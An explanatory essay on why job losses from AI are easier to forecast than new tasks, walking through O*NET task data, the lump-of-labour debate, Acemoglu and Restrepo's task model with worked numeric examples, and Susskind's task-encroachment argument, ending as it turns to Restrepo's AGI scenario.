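# Why job losses from AI are easier to foresee than the new tasks that will appear, and how the task model of labour treats unknown tasks

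## Jobs, occupations and tasks

Artificial intelligence (AI) takes over some of the work that people do now and creates new kinds of work. Economists have mostly studied the first effect. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on generative AI, which produces text, images and code, and found that most studies look at job loss and job change and few at job creation. They knew of no academic work that tries to predict new occupations systematically, though some policy reports speculate about them.

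Job losses from AI are easier to foresee than new tasks largely because forecasters work from government lists of existing occupations and what people in each one do. They can go down such a list and mark the tasks a machine could handle, but there is no list of work that does not exist yet. We should therefore expect forecasts to name more threatened jobs than new ones even if the losses and gains were going to balance, so the difference is poor evidence about whether they will.

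### A job taken apart

Statisticians distinguish between a job and an occupation, though everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* defines a job as the set of work activities that one individual performs, which varies with the employer. An occupation is a group of jobs in which everyone performs certain defining tasks. For example, a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse" holds a job within the occupation of registered nurse. The ILO (2007), the United Nations' labour agency, adopted nearly the same definitions for its international classification.

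A task is smaller than a job or an occupation. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define it as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and distinguish it from a skill, the stock of capabilities that a worker brings to the task. Reconciling an account, for example, is a task that draws on the skill of being careful with figures.

Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks are a convenient example, partly because the United States had about 1.6 million of them in 2024. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's occupation database, the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), lists 28 tasks. Clerks check postings for mathematical accuracy, match order forms with invoices, reconcile bank records, prepare payrolls and trial balances, complete tax forms, and answer the telephone. Each task has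 an importance score out of 100, such as 94 for using accounting software and 64 for maintaining inventory records.

Thirteen of the 28 tasks are "core" and the other fifteen are "supplemental". O*NET's *Task Statements* defines a core task as one with a relevance of at least 67% and an average importance rating of at least 3. Payroll scores 93 for importance but is supplemental because it is relevant to too few of the clerks. So no single clerk does everything on the list, and two clerks with the same title may have only some tasks in common.

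A forecaster can ask whether AI can do each of a bookkeeper's 28 tasks, and some of those questions are easy to answer. This is more useful than asking whether AI can replace bookkeepers, a question with no clear answer.

*The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, warns against crossing the easily automated tasks off a list and treating the remainder as what is left of the job. When software takes over a clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work may be exceptions, problem-solving and talking to clients. That job is more demanding and fewer people qualify for it, and its pay can rise while the number of clerks falls. Gans also gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians. If AI begins to read the images, the hospital might combine consultation with supervision of the AI model in one broad role, or give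 the two to different specialists. A list of what radiologists did beforehand is not enough to predict which it will choose.

### Why economists began to count tasks

Before the 2000s, economists usually measured what an occupation demanded by the average schooling of the people in it. They had noticed that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates, and they called this pattern skill-biased technical change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that the phrase only labels the correlation, without explaining what computers do that makes graduates more valuable.

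"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change", a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, describes work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or communicating a piece of information. It compares the modern computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A computer also carries out stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency, but much faster. The paper calls a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. It explains non-routine tasks with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "We can know more than we can tell". A good driver, for example, cannot explain the skill to a programmer as a full set of rules.

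Routine in this sense does not mean dull or low-paid, and it cuts across the line between office work and manual work. Their examples fall into four groups:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing people |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Janitorial services, truck driving |

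Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make them more productive in non-routine analytic and interactive tasks, as when a quick bibliographic search improves a lawyer's research. They expected computers to do little to replace or assist janitors and truck drivers.

To test this, they joined ratings of job content from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor, to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. They then ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved, with the average job of 1960 at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average job was at about the 62nd percentile for non-routine interactive tasks and the 44th for routine cognitive ones. The shift was concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. The association between computerisation and the shift in tasks was small and statistically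 insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread, which is some evidence that the later shift did not simply continue an older trend.

The task model accounted for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same. Counting only the workers in each occupation would have missed these changes, which helps explain why economists switched from occupations to tasks as their unit of measurement.

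The line that Autor, Levy and Murnane drew between work for people and work for machines is now out of date. Their two examples of non-routine work were driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque. Driverless taxis now do the first, banking software does the second, and language models write legal drafts. Autor, Levy and Murnane had allowed for such changes. They wrote that these tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and their definition depends on what programmers can do at a given date. A forecaster in 2003 could easily have misjudged which tasks machines would take over, but driving, diagnosis and legal writing were already on the list, so anyone could have asked whether machines would do them.

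### O*NET as a list of existing work

*Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) calls O*NET the standard taxonomy of work but says the measurement of tasks "needs substantial work". O*NET's August 2026 release contains 18,838 task statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. The task ratings come mostly from people who do the work and from experts on the occupation, and staff update them in batches. The August release included new ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations that have task ratings (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026).

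A task list compiled this way lags behind the work it describes. For example, the core tasks listed for bookkeeping clerks still include operating "10-key calculators, typewriters, and copy machines", with an importance score of 87.

O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file holds 338 entries, fewer than one for every fifty established tasks, and some of those are revisions of old statements. O*NET explains that analysts write the entries from surveyed workers' comments, research into emerging technologies and information from professional associations. In each case, someone has already begun to do the work or the technology at least exists, so the file is an early record and contains no predictions. For example, O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records a batch of drone-related tasks for 55 occupations, which analysts could add because drones were already in use.

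The list of occupations changes even more slowly. The federal classification had 662 detailed occupations in 1977 and has 867 in its current version, which dates from 2018. An occupation gets its own entry only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it. There is no fixed minimum size, but surveys struggle to find workers who are scattered across the economy, so a small occupation concentrated in one industry may qualify when a larger, scattered one does not. Until an occupation qualifies, its workers are counted in a residual category with "All Other" in the title. The 2018 revision took more than five years and produced a net gain of 27 detailed occupations. The next takes effect in 2028, so a kind of work that became common in 2019 will have waited nine years for its own entry.

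The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not add every new job title to its classification, because doing so would make its figures hard to compare from one year to the next. As a result, the standard data are useful for studying what machines might take over but contain almost nothing about what people might do instead.

### The lump of labour

Analyses that start from a list of existing tasks face an old objection. The lump of labour fallacy, as economists call it, is the inference that work will run out if machines take over the listed tasks one by one.

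The phrase "lump of labour" comes from an 1891 article by the British economist David Schloss, which Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* identifies as "Why Working-Men Dislike Piece Work". Schloss attributed to workers the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that the more one man does, the less remains for others. It is doubtful that workers held such a theory. EconoSpeak's companion post of the same title (2016) argues that Schloss was caricaturing a class he looked down on, and that "lump o' labour" was ordinary working-class slang, which a novelist had used in a character's dialogue decades earlier. This is a reasonable objection to Schloss's account of workers, but the belief itself is still false.

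The standard objection is that the amount of work to be done is not fixed. When workers or machines become more productive, goods get cheaper and people's incomes buy more. People always want more than they have, so they spend the difference, and somebody has to produce what they buy. If software halves the cost of bookkeeping, a firm's customers or owners have more money to spend on things like restaurant meals or roof repairs.

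Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, accept all this but call the argument "not as ironclad as it may appear". They question the last step, from more production to more work for people, which depends on the labour share, the fraction of value added that goes to workers as pay. (Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought in.) Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, a labour share of 60%. If output doubles and the share holds, workers receive 120. If output doubles but the share falls to 30%, workers still receive 60, and all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, software and buildings.

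For much of the twentieth century the labour share of income was roughly constant, and economists could assume it would stay that way. Since the early 2000s it has fallen in many industrial countries, most steeply in the United States, where it has dropped by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of its earlier level. Economists still disagree about the cause. Many studies of industries and firms link the adoption of new technology to a falling labour share, but some prominent ones find no such link.

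A machine that does a whole task, unlike a better tool, can break the link between demand for a product and demand for the people who used to make it. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran the American telephone network as a monopoly, introduced mechanical switching city by city, and local employment of telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% within a decade of the change. After that, extra calls created demand for switching equipment but hardly any for operators. This example covers only one occupation and doesn't show what work those women and the next generation found elsewhere. If machines could replace workers in most tasks, people would spend the money they saved on one product on other products that machines also make.

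The common claim that people will always have a comparative advantage in something is close to true by definition, but it implies less than it seems to. Having a comparative advantage in a task means being relatively better at it than at other tasks, compared with a rival. Suppose a clerk can do ten reconciliations or five client calls in an hour, and an AI system can do a thousand reconciliations or fifty calls. The system is better at both, by a factor of a hundred at reconciliations but only ten at calls, so the clerk's comparative advantage is in calls.

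Whether the clerk can live on the pay for calls depends on what the system costs to run. At a wage of $24 an hour, close to the O*NET median for the occupation, the clerk does a reconciliation for $2.40 and a call for $4.80. A system that costs $1,000 an hour does a reconciliation for $1 and a call for $20, so the employer uses it for reconciliations and keeps the clerk for calls. If the system's cost falls to $100 an hour, it does a call for $2, which the clerk can match only at a wage of $10 an hour. The clerk still has the same comparative advantage in calls, but that determines only who does which task, not whether the pay is enough to live on. Autor, Chin and colleagues note in a footnote that, as machines take over more and more tasks, the wage for a given amount of work falls towards the cost of having a machine do it, which "may not be a subsistence wage".

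Labour's share of income has risen in some decades and fallen in others, and people now work in a wider variety of occupations than they did when farms, mills and mines employed so many of them. If machines only took tasks away, the share should have drifted down and people should have crowded into a shrinking range of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues attribute the difference to new tasks that need human expertise. Automation lowers labour's share of income, which economists call the displacement effect, and new tasks raise it, which they call the reinstatement effect. The argument that the amount of work is not fixed gives good grounds for expecting more output, but whether people will produce it depends heavily on new tasks, and O*NET can list those only after somebody has started doing them.

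## Automation and new tasks in the task model

In Joseph Zeira's 1998 version of the task model, innovations move one line of production after another from workers to machines, and none moves back. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added to the model a second kind of innovation, new tasks that go to people, in *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016). Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) simplified the model and used it to study the pay of American workers since the Second World War.

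### Tasks on a line

Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing and transport. The model places tasks like these on a line, from those in which machines are relatively good, on the left, to those in which people are relatively good, on the right. This order is unrelated to the order in which a firm does the tasks. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1.

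A point called I lies somewhere between the two ends of the line. Machines, which here include software, can do every task to the left of I, and only people can do the tasks to the right of it. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, machines do the tasks from 0 to 0.4 and people do the remaining 60% of the line.

Automation is an increase in I, which means that a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before. New tasks increase N and are added at the right-hand end of the line, where the model assumes that people have the advantage. Because the length of the line is fixed, each new task pushes an old one off the left-hand end. Acemoglu and Restrepo think of a new task as a better version of an old one that goes out of use. For example, a computerised office doesn't need nineteenth-century bookkeeping methods.

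A firm keeps a person on a task if the person is cheaper than the machine, even if the machine can do the task, as with the bookkeeping clerk's client calls. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) show that when cost, not technology, limits automation, a further increase in I changes neither wages nor output. The 2019 version leaves this case aside and assumes that machines are cheaper for every task up to I and that firms adopt new tasks as soon as they appear.

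### Output and the labour share

The next step is to work out how much the economy produces. A worker's output in a task depends on how good workers are at that task, γ_L, and on how productive they are in general, A_L. Machines have the corresponding terms γ_K and A_K. The firm spreads its workers over the tasks to the right of I and its machines over the tasks to the left, and then combines the results. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that total output is

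Y = Π × {Γ^(1/σ) × (A_L L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Γ)^(1/σ) × (A_K K)^((σ−1)/σ)}^(σ/(σ−1))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Output, measured as value added |
| L and K | The amounts of labour and capital in use |
| A_L and A_K | How productive labour and capital are across all their tasks |
| σ (sigma) | The elasticity of substitution: how easily more of one task makes up for less of another |
| Γ (capital gamma) | The fraction of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are in their own tasks |
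| Π (capital pi) | The productivity gained by giving tasks to whichever of the two does them more cheaply |

This is a standard textbook production function except for Γ and Π. The weights on labour and capital, which are constants in the textbook version, depend here on I and N, so a new technology can change them. Γ always falls when I rises and always rises when N rises.

The labour share, s, follows from the production function once there is a price for each input. Call the wage W and the cost of using a unit of capital R. Then

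s = 1 / {1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((R/A_K)/(W/A_L))^(1−σ)}

W/A_L is the wage adjusted for productivity, and R/A_K is the same thing for capital. So the labour share can change for two reasons. Changes in these prices lead firms to shift spending between the tasks that people do and the tasks that machines do, and changes in Γ alter which tasks each does.

Prices affect the labour share much less than Γ does for realistic values of σ. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 as their main estimate of σ. Suppose Γ is 0.6 and the two adjusted prices start out equal, so the labour share is 60%. If labour then becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, the share rises only to about 60.5%. If machines instead take over enough tasks to cut Γ to 0.5 while prices stay the same, the share falls to 50%.

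The formulas are much simpler when σ is exactly 1. Each task then receives a fixed fraction of total spending, and the price term drops out because its exponent is zero. Γ is just the length of the line that people cover:

s = N − I

This case is close enough to the estimates of σ to be a reasonable guide, and most of the logic is visible in it.

### Why automation can raise or lower pay

Total pay, or the wage bill, is output multiplied by the labour share. Automation raises output because firms replace labour with something cheaper, and higher output increases the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. Automation also lowers the labour share because people do fewer of the tasks, which is the displacement effect.

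The displacement effect always lowers the labour share in the industry that automates, whatever the value of σ. Wages fall relative to the cost of capital when machines take over tasks, but with given amounts of labour and capital, the labour share is still lower after this adjustment. Whether total pay falls depends on how much output grows.

If N = 1 and I = 0.4, labour's share is 0.6, so workers receive 60 when output is 100. If machines then become able to do another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.5 and labour's share falls to 0.5. Output would have to rise by 20%, to 120, for workers to receive 60 again.

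How much output rises depends on how much money the machines save. When σ is 1, Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the productivity effect reduces to the logarithm of the ratio of a person's cost to the machine's cost in the newly automated task. The table applies this formula to the example, with the amounts of labour and capital held fixed and the ratio averaged over the newly automated tasks.

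| A person's cost as a multiple of the machine's | Output | Labour share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 1.1 | 101 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 107 | 0.5 | 53.6 |
| 6.2 | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.5 | 62.9 |

A firm gains from a machine that does the work at half the cost of workers, but total pay falls by about 11%. Total pay rises only if the machine does the work for less than about a sixth of what the workers cost.

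Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace "so-so technologies". The machine in the table's second row is one. Such machines displace as many people as better ones do but add very little output to make up for it. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced human agents but which most people consider poor. They conclude that, contrary to a common presumption, "brilliant" automation threatens jobs and wages less than so-so automation does.

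This is right when the number of automated tasks is fixed, but a brilliant technology will probably take over more tasks than a so-so one. The more tasks machines already do, the harder it is for the productivity effect to make up for automating the next one. When σ = 1, automating one more task raises total pay only if the natural logarithm of the ratio of a person's cost to the machine's exceeds 1/s, where s is the labour share. A person therefore has to cost more than 5.3 times as much as the machine when the labour share is 60%, and more than about 148 times as much when it is 20%.

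The same formula explains why a technology could help workers in one country and hurt them in another: replacing a worker with a machine saves more where wages are higher. In Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly and middle-aged production workers are scarce, automation appears to have had better effects on labour demand than in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this scarcity is the reason. They similarly suggest that the United States grew faster than Britain in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarcer, so firms had more reason to mechanise and gained more when they did.

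All of these calculations hold the amount of capital fixed, which is a bad assumption over a long enough period. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) also let people save and invest in response to the new technology. Automation makes capital more profitable, so investors build more of it until its return falls back to the old level. The extra capital raises the demand for labour in the remaining tasks, and the productivity gains go entirely to workers. If a technology that costs half as much as a person automates another 1% of the tasks, and the labour share starts at 60%, wages fall by about 1% with capital fixed. Once capital has adjusted, they are about 1.2% higher than at the start.

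The pessimistic result applies to the short run, while the optimistic one describes an end state that could take a long time to reach. The optimistic result also assumes that investors will supply as much capital as is needed at the old rate of return. The labour share is lower in both cases, because even when wages eventually rise, output rises by more.

A fall in the wage bill, or total pay, could mean lower wages, fewer jobs or both, depending on how willing people are to work for less and how easily wages can fall. The 2019 paper does not settle which of these happens. The 2016 paper includes a simple model of how much people choose to work, in which automation always lowers employment when capital is fixed, even where it raises wages. This result depends on the preferences the authors assume, though they expect automation to tend to lower employment under other assumptions too.

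### What new tasks add

Suppose automation has raised I to 0.5, and firms then create new tasks that raise N from 1 to 1.1. The line now runs from 0.1 to 1.1. Machines do the part from 0.1 to 0.5 and people do the part from 0.5 to 1.1, so the labour share is back at 0.6.

The oldest tasks done by machines have gone out of use, and people do the new tasks that replaced them. The labour share therefore rises, although people have not regained any of the automated tasks. This rise is the reinstatement effect. New tasks also have a productivity effect, because firms adopt them only if they produce more for the money than the tasks they replace. Because both effects favour labour, new tasks always raise total pay. In the case where the machine costs half as much as a person, automation had cut total pay from 60 to 53.6. With the labour share back at 0.6 and output at 107 or more, workers receive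 at least 64.

If automation (I) and the creation of new tasks (N) advance by the same amount, the labour share stays constant, so a constant share doesn't rule out that machines have been replacing people. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement and reinstatement almost exactly cancelled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987, and that displacement has been stronger since.

The numbers in this example depend on the assumption that new tasks replace old ones. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Restrepo consider an alternative in which the line runs from 0 to N and gets longer, so that firms do the new tasks in addition to the old ones. They say that nothing major changes, which is true of the direction of the effects but not of their size. With σ = 1 the labour share becomes (N − I)/N, and after I has risen to 0.5, N has to reach 1.25 to restore a share of 0.6. That takes two and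 a half times as many new tasks as in the main version, because the new tasks no longer replace tasks done by machines.

### American farms, 1850–1910

Acemoglu and Restrepo's main historical example is the mechanisation of American farming in the second half of the nineteenth century, when horse-powered reapers, harvesters and ploughs took over work that people had done by hand. In *Factor Shares, 1850-1910*, Budd (1960) calculated from census data and earlier estimates that labour's share of farm income fell from 33% in 1850 to 17% in 1910. In the rest of the private economy, which Budd calls industry, the share rose from 47% in 1850 to a peak of about 57% in 1890, and was 55% in 1910.

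In the model's terms, I rose in farming and N rose in industry. Cotton mills, offices and farm-equipment factories all hired people for kinds of work that had hardly existed before. There was also a third effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the composition effect and which a model of a single industry cannot show. As farming mechanised, the economy shifted towards industry, and farming's part of private income fell from 36% to about 20%. Industry paid out more of its income in wages than farming did, so this shift by itself raised labour's share in the whole economy. By Budd's estimates, wages rose from 41% of private income in 1850 to 46% in 1910, even though labour's share of farm income had halved, and most of the rise came from farming's smaller part in the economy.

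This example illustrates well how the effects fit together, but Budd gives several reasons to be careful with it as evidence. The most important is that these shares count only the wages of hired workers, while most people who worked on farms were farmers, their relatives or, before the Civil War, slaves. Budd therefore made a second set of estimates, which credit farmers and their families with what a hired hand would have earned. Labour's share of farm income still falls a long way, from 93% to 61%, so the displacement effect on farms remains. But on this measure farming paid out more of its income to labour than industry did, about 70% on average against 60%. The composition effect of the shift out of farming therefore lowered labour's share of private income instead of raising it, and that share fell by about 6 percentage points over the period.

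About 11 of the 16 percentage points by which the farm share fell came between 1860 and 1870, the decade in which slavery ended. Before emancipation, slaves' output counted towards farm income, but they received no wages and Budd did not count them as hired workers. Afterwards, many became hired workers, and the hired share of the farm workforce rose from 24% to 37%. Budd's series corrects for changes in that percentage, and the correction produces most of the sudden drop. Without it, the farm share hardly moved in that decade and fell more gradually over the whole period, from about 32% to 15%. Reapers probably explain some of this decline, but the figures cannot separate their effect from that of abolition.

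Reinstatement accounts for only part of the rise in industry's labour share. Budd attributes about half of the increase after 1870 to the growing proportion of people who worked for an employer rather than themselves. A shopkeeper who closes the shop and takes a job in a department store adds to the wage share without doing any new task.

### Models in which technology only makes people or machines better

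Before the task model, economists usually wrote production as Y = F(A_K K, A_L L), where output Y depends on capital K and labour L, and technology can improve only by raising A_K or A_L. A rise in A_L makes workers more productive in everything they do, and a rise in A_K does the same for capital. Economists call this factor-augmenting technology. The task model includes it as a special case, in which I and N never change.

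In this special case, technology is unlikely to hurt workers. Suppose labour's share of income is 60%, σ is 0.8, and the amounts of labour and capital are fixed. A 1% rise in A_L then raises output by 0.6% and total pay by 0.5%, while a 1% rise in A_K raises output by 0.4% and total pay by 0.5%. More productive capital always raises the demand for labour. More productive labour does so as long as σ is greater than capital's share of income, which is 0.4 here, and estimates of σ are well above that. An economist who used only the older model would almost automatically conclude that technical progress is good for wages, because the model does not allow machines to take over workers' tasks.

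When a warehouse replaces its old inventory software with a faster system, no one loses a task, and both output and demand for the people who work alongside the system rise. If the warehouse installs the same system where clerks used to keep the records by hand, the clerks lose their tasks, and total pay can fall. The older model treats both changes as improvements in capital.

In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) extend the argument to tools that help workers. They think "augmenting technology" is a misleading catch-all for such tools. A better drill makes people more productive only at drilling. If customers don't want much more drilling when it gets cheaper, firms need fewer hours of it, and drillers' wages can fall. By contrast, a new task for the same workers always raises their wages. Both technologies "augment" labour in the everyday sense, so workers can gain or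 lose from a technology described that way.

*Tasks at work* also drops the assumption, needed in simpler versions of the task model, that all workers are alike. When machines take over tasks from one group of workers, that group competes for tasks that other groups do, which lowers wages even for people whose own work has not been automated. In the older models, technology that makes skilled workers more productive always raises the real wages of unskilled workers too, even as the gap between them widens. That is hard to reconcile with recent US history, in which the real wages of less-educated workers have stagnated or fallen.

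Acemoglu and colleagues compared the two approaches by dividing American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth. Differences in how many tasks each group lost to automation and how many new ones it gained account for 67% to 84% of the differences in wage growth between groups from 1980 to 2016. Measures of skill-biased factor-augmenting technology account for at most a few percentage points.

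This is fairly strong evidence that it matters who does which task, but much weaker evidence about whether automation raises or lowers pay overall. Comparing groups shows who gained relative to whom, so it misses any productivity gain that raised everybody's wages equally. To estimate that gain, Acemoglu and colleagues have to use the model and supply figures for how much each technology saves.

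## How the model represents tasks that do not yet exist

New tasks have no names in the task model. When firms create some, N rises, say from 1 to 1.1, and the only other facts the equations use are that people do the new tasks and how productive people are in them. The model gives the same wages and output whether the new work is computer support or meeting planning.

The model represents automation just as abstractly, with I as a point on a line. But the tasks to the right of I already exist, so a forecaster can use O*NET to turn a rise in I into a list of threatened tasks. For a rise in N, the forecaster has only a total, such as "a tenth of all tasks will be new".

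The model can include new tasks before anyone can name them. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that management analyst was a new job title in 1980 and radiology technician in 1990. An economist in 1970 could have allowed for both by raising N, without any idea of either job. Raising N is a sensible way to work out how many new tasks it would take to offset a given amount of automation, but it provides no evidence that so many will appear or that people will do them.

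### The assumed human advantage

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2016 paper, a machine is equally productive in every task it can do, while people's productivity rises steadily from the left of the line to the right. New tasks join the line on the right, so the model's setup gives people a larger advantage in them than in any older task. In the version with economic growth, a person's output in the task at point i is proportional to e^(Ai), where A is a positive constant. If A is 0.5, people are about 65% more productive in the newest task than in the oldest. Each increase in N raises people's productivity in the newest task, and long-run growth comes from that rise.

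This assumption is their answer to the economist Wassily Leontief, who suggested in 1983 that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. They argue that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks.

In each decade since 1980, American occupations with more new job titles employed people with more years of schooling, and the schooling of workers in those occupations then declined over the following decades. So educated workers probably take up new work first, and others follow as it becomes standard. In an extension of the model, the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers stays constant in the long run if the unskilled catch up fully, and grows without limit if they don't. But this evidence compares groups of workers, so it doesn't directly test the model's assumption, which compares people with machines.

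The model also assumes that inventors automate tasks from left to right, so machines reach a new task only after taking over every older one. If people do 60% of the tasks on the line, and I and N both advance by 0.02 a year, a new task stays with people for 30 years. A technology that could do new tasks as soon as they appeared would reduce this to zero, even if it was still bad at some old ones.

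The simple version of the model also assumes that firms adopt new tasks immediately. This is reasonable only if a person in the newest task costs less than a machine in the oldest task, which it replaces. If capital is so abundant that machines are very cheap, firms ignore the new task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the less interesting case and do not consider it until the full model.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo note that capital can have the advantage in some new tasks, though they concentrate on those in which labour does. In the earlier example, I was 0.5 and a rise in N from 1 to 1.1 brought the labour share back to 0.6. If machines do the new tasks instead, the line still runs from 0.1 to 1.1, but people do only the part from 0.5 to 1, so the labour share stays at 0.5 and the reinstatement effect is zero.

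### Firms that choose what to invent

To explain why new tasks would keep pace with automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo's full model adds a fixed number of scientists, who either automate existing tasks or create new ones. They choose whichever work pays better, and the pay depends on how much money an invention saves. Automating a task saves more when labour is expensive relative to capital, while creating a new task for people saves more when labour is relatively cheap.

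If a run of successful automation projects raises I faster than N, workers crowd into fewer tasks, and the cost of using a person falls in the next task to be automated. A machine for that task would save less than the last one did, so automation becomes less profitable. Scientists move into creating new tasks until N has caught up, and the labour share and employment return to their starting levels.

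This correction is not guaranteed, because new tasks become less profitable too. Once investors have added more capital, automation raises wages, which makes it more expensive to employ people in the newest tasks. Scientists shift from automation to creating new tasks only if the profit from automation falls faster than the profit from new tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the economy corrects itself after a burst of automation if scientists are good enough at automating tasks relative to creating them. When the profit per automated task falls, a scientist who can automate ten tasks in the time it takes to create one loses that profit on all ten, and so has a stronger reason to switch to creating tasks. If automating is harder than this, the economy may have several possible long-run states, and if it is hard enough, nobody automates anything.

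Whether labour recovers depends on what set off the automation:

| What happens | Where the economy settles |
|---|---|
| A run of automation inventions arrives by chance | The labour share and employment return to their old levels |
| Automating becomes permanently easier relative to creating tasks | The labour share and employment stabilise at lower levels |
| Capital becomes cheap enough relative to labour | Machines can end up doing every task, with a labour share of zero |

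In the middle case, productivity growth can slow while the economy moves to its new equilibrium. Scientists switch from creating new tasks to automating existing ones, which slows growth if the new tasks would have raised output by more.

The last case depends on the return savers require, because in the long run investors keep building machines as long as they earn it. If machines did everything, output would be proportional to the number of machines. Suppose such an economy could produce 12 a year for every 100 invested. If savers required only 10, including the cost of wear, they would keep building machines indefinitely, output would grow without workers, and people would be too expensive for anyone to create tasks for them. If savers required 15, some tasks would always remain with people. More patient savers, or a technology that raised the 12, could therefore move the economy from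 the second outcome to the first. AI could plausibly be such a technology.

The self-correction also depends on patent law. In the main version, whoever automates a task must compensate the owner of the technology that workers used for it, so an inventor earns only the gain over the old method. Acemoglu and Restrepo also tried the more usual assumption in growth theory, that newcomers owe nothing to the firms they displace. Under that assumption, inventors care about the whole revenue from their machine rather than how much cheaper it is than a worker. Automation also makes further automation more profitable, because new tasks replace the automated ones less often. If all tasks are equally hard to automate, the economy has no stable middle position and drifts towards machines doing all tasks or none.

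This is a serious weakness, since a firm that sells software to replace clerks doesn't normally compensate the makers of the clerks' old tools. Stability can return if automation becomes hard enough as machines approach the newest tasks. In that case, the self-correction again depends on the assumption that new tasks are difficult for machines.

### Task encroachment

Recent task models no longer fix in advance which existing tasks machines can do, but they still assume that any entirely new task will suit people better than machines, as the economist Daniel Susskind points out in *Technological Unemployment* (2021). He rejects this assumption and thinks that "task encroachment", his term for the gradual spread of machines into human work, could reach new tasks as well.

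Economists usually reply to worries about automation by pointing to ways technology helps workers, such as better tools and higher spending. Susskind accepts these but notes that they benefit workers only in tasks that people can do more cheaply than machines. Better tools for candle-makers would do little for employment now that machines make the candles. Satellite navigation made human drivers better, but in a driverless car it guides the machine. In HRM Online he puts it as "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor". As machines spread, they take over people's tasks and leave fewer in which technology can help people.

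Machines could be good at new tasks. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, argues that economists underestimated machines because they expected machines to follow the same rules as people. A system built at Stanford diagnoses skin cancer from photographs using patterns from 129,450 past cases, and those patterns need not resemble a doctor's reasoning. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, won a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol with a move that experts had long considered awful. Machines may therefore be able to do a task even if nobody can explain how to do it.

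The skin cancer system also suggests the best defence of Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption, because it needed 129,450 past cases and a new task has none. People can often start unfamiliar work from a few instructions, so they might keep an advantage until enough examples accumulate. But AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games by playing against itself for three days, which was possible because a program can tell who has won. People's advantage is probably weakest in new tasks where success is easy to check.

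*A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017) works out how encroachment would affect pay. Every good requires two tasks. "Traditional" capital does one, which no worker can do, and either a worker or "advanced" capital does the other. Advanced capital becomes more productive every year, and savers build more of it. Workers keep their comparative advantage in the most complex tasks, but the range of goods they help to make keeps shrinking.

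If half of all spending goes on the contested tasks, and advanced capital does those tasks for 40% of goods, workers receive 30% of income. When it does them for 90% of goods, workers receive 5%. In the long run workers lose all their tasks, and their wages fall to zero as this happens.

The model is this bleak because of two features. First, it has a fixed range of goods and no new tasks, so nothing can offset the encroachment. Second, every good requires some traditional capital, and the stock of it is fixed. As advanced capital multiplies, it competes with workers for this stock, which raises the rent and leaves workers with less and less to work with. Without the second feature, wages would not have to fall to zero. Susskind treats a permanent shortage of work as a possibility, not a forecast, and in his April 2026 lecture *A World Without Work* he again called it possible but not inevitable.

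### An economy in which machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who built the earlier models with Acemoglu, considers a more extreme case. He assumes that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

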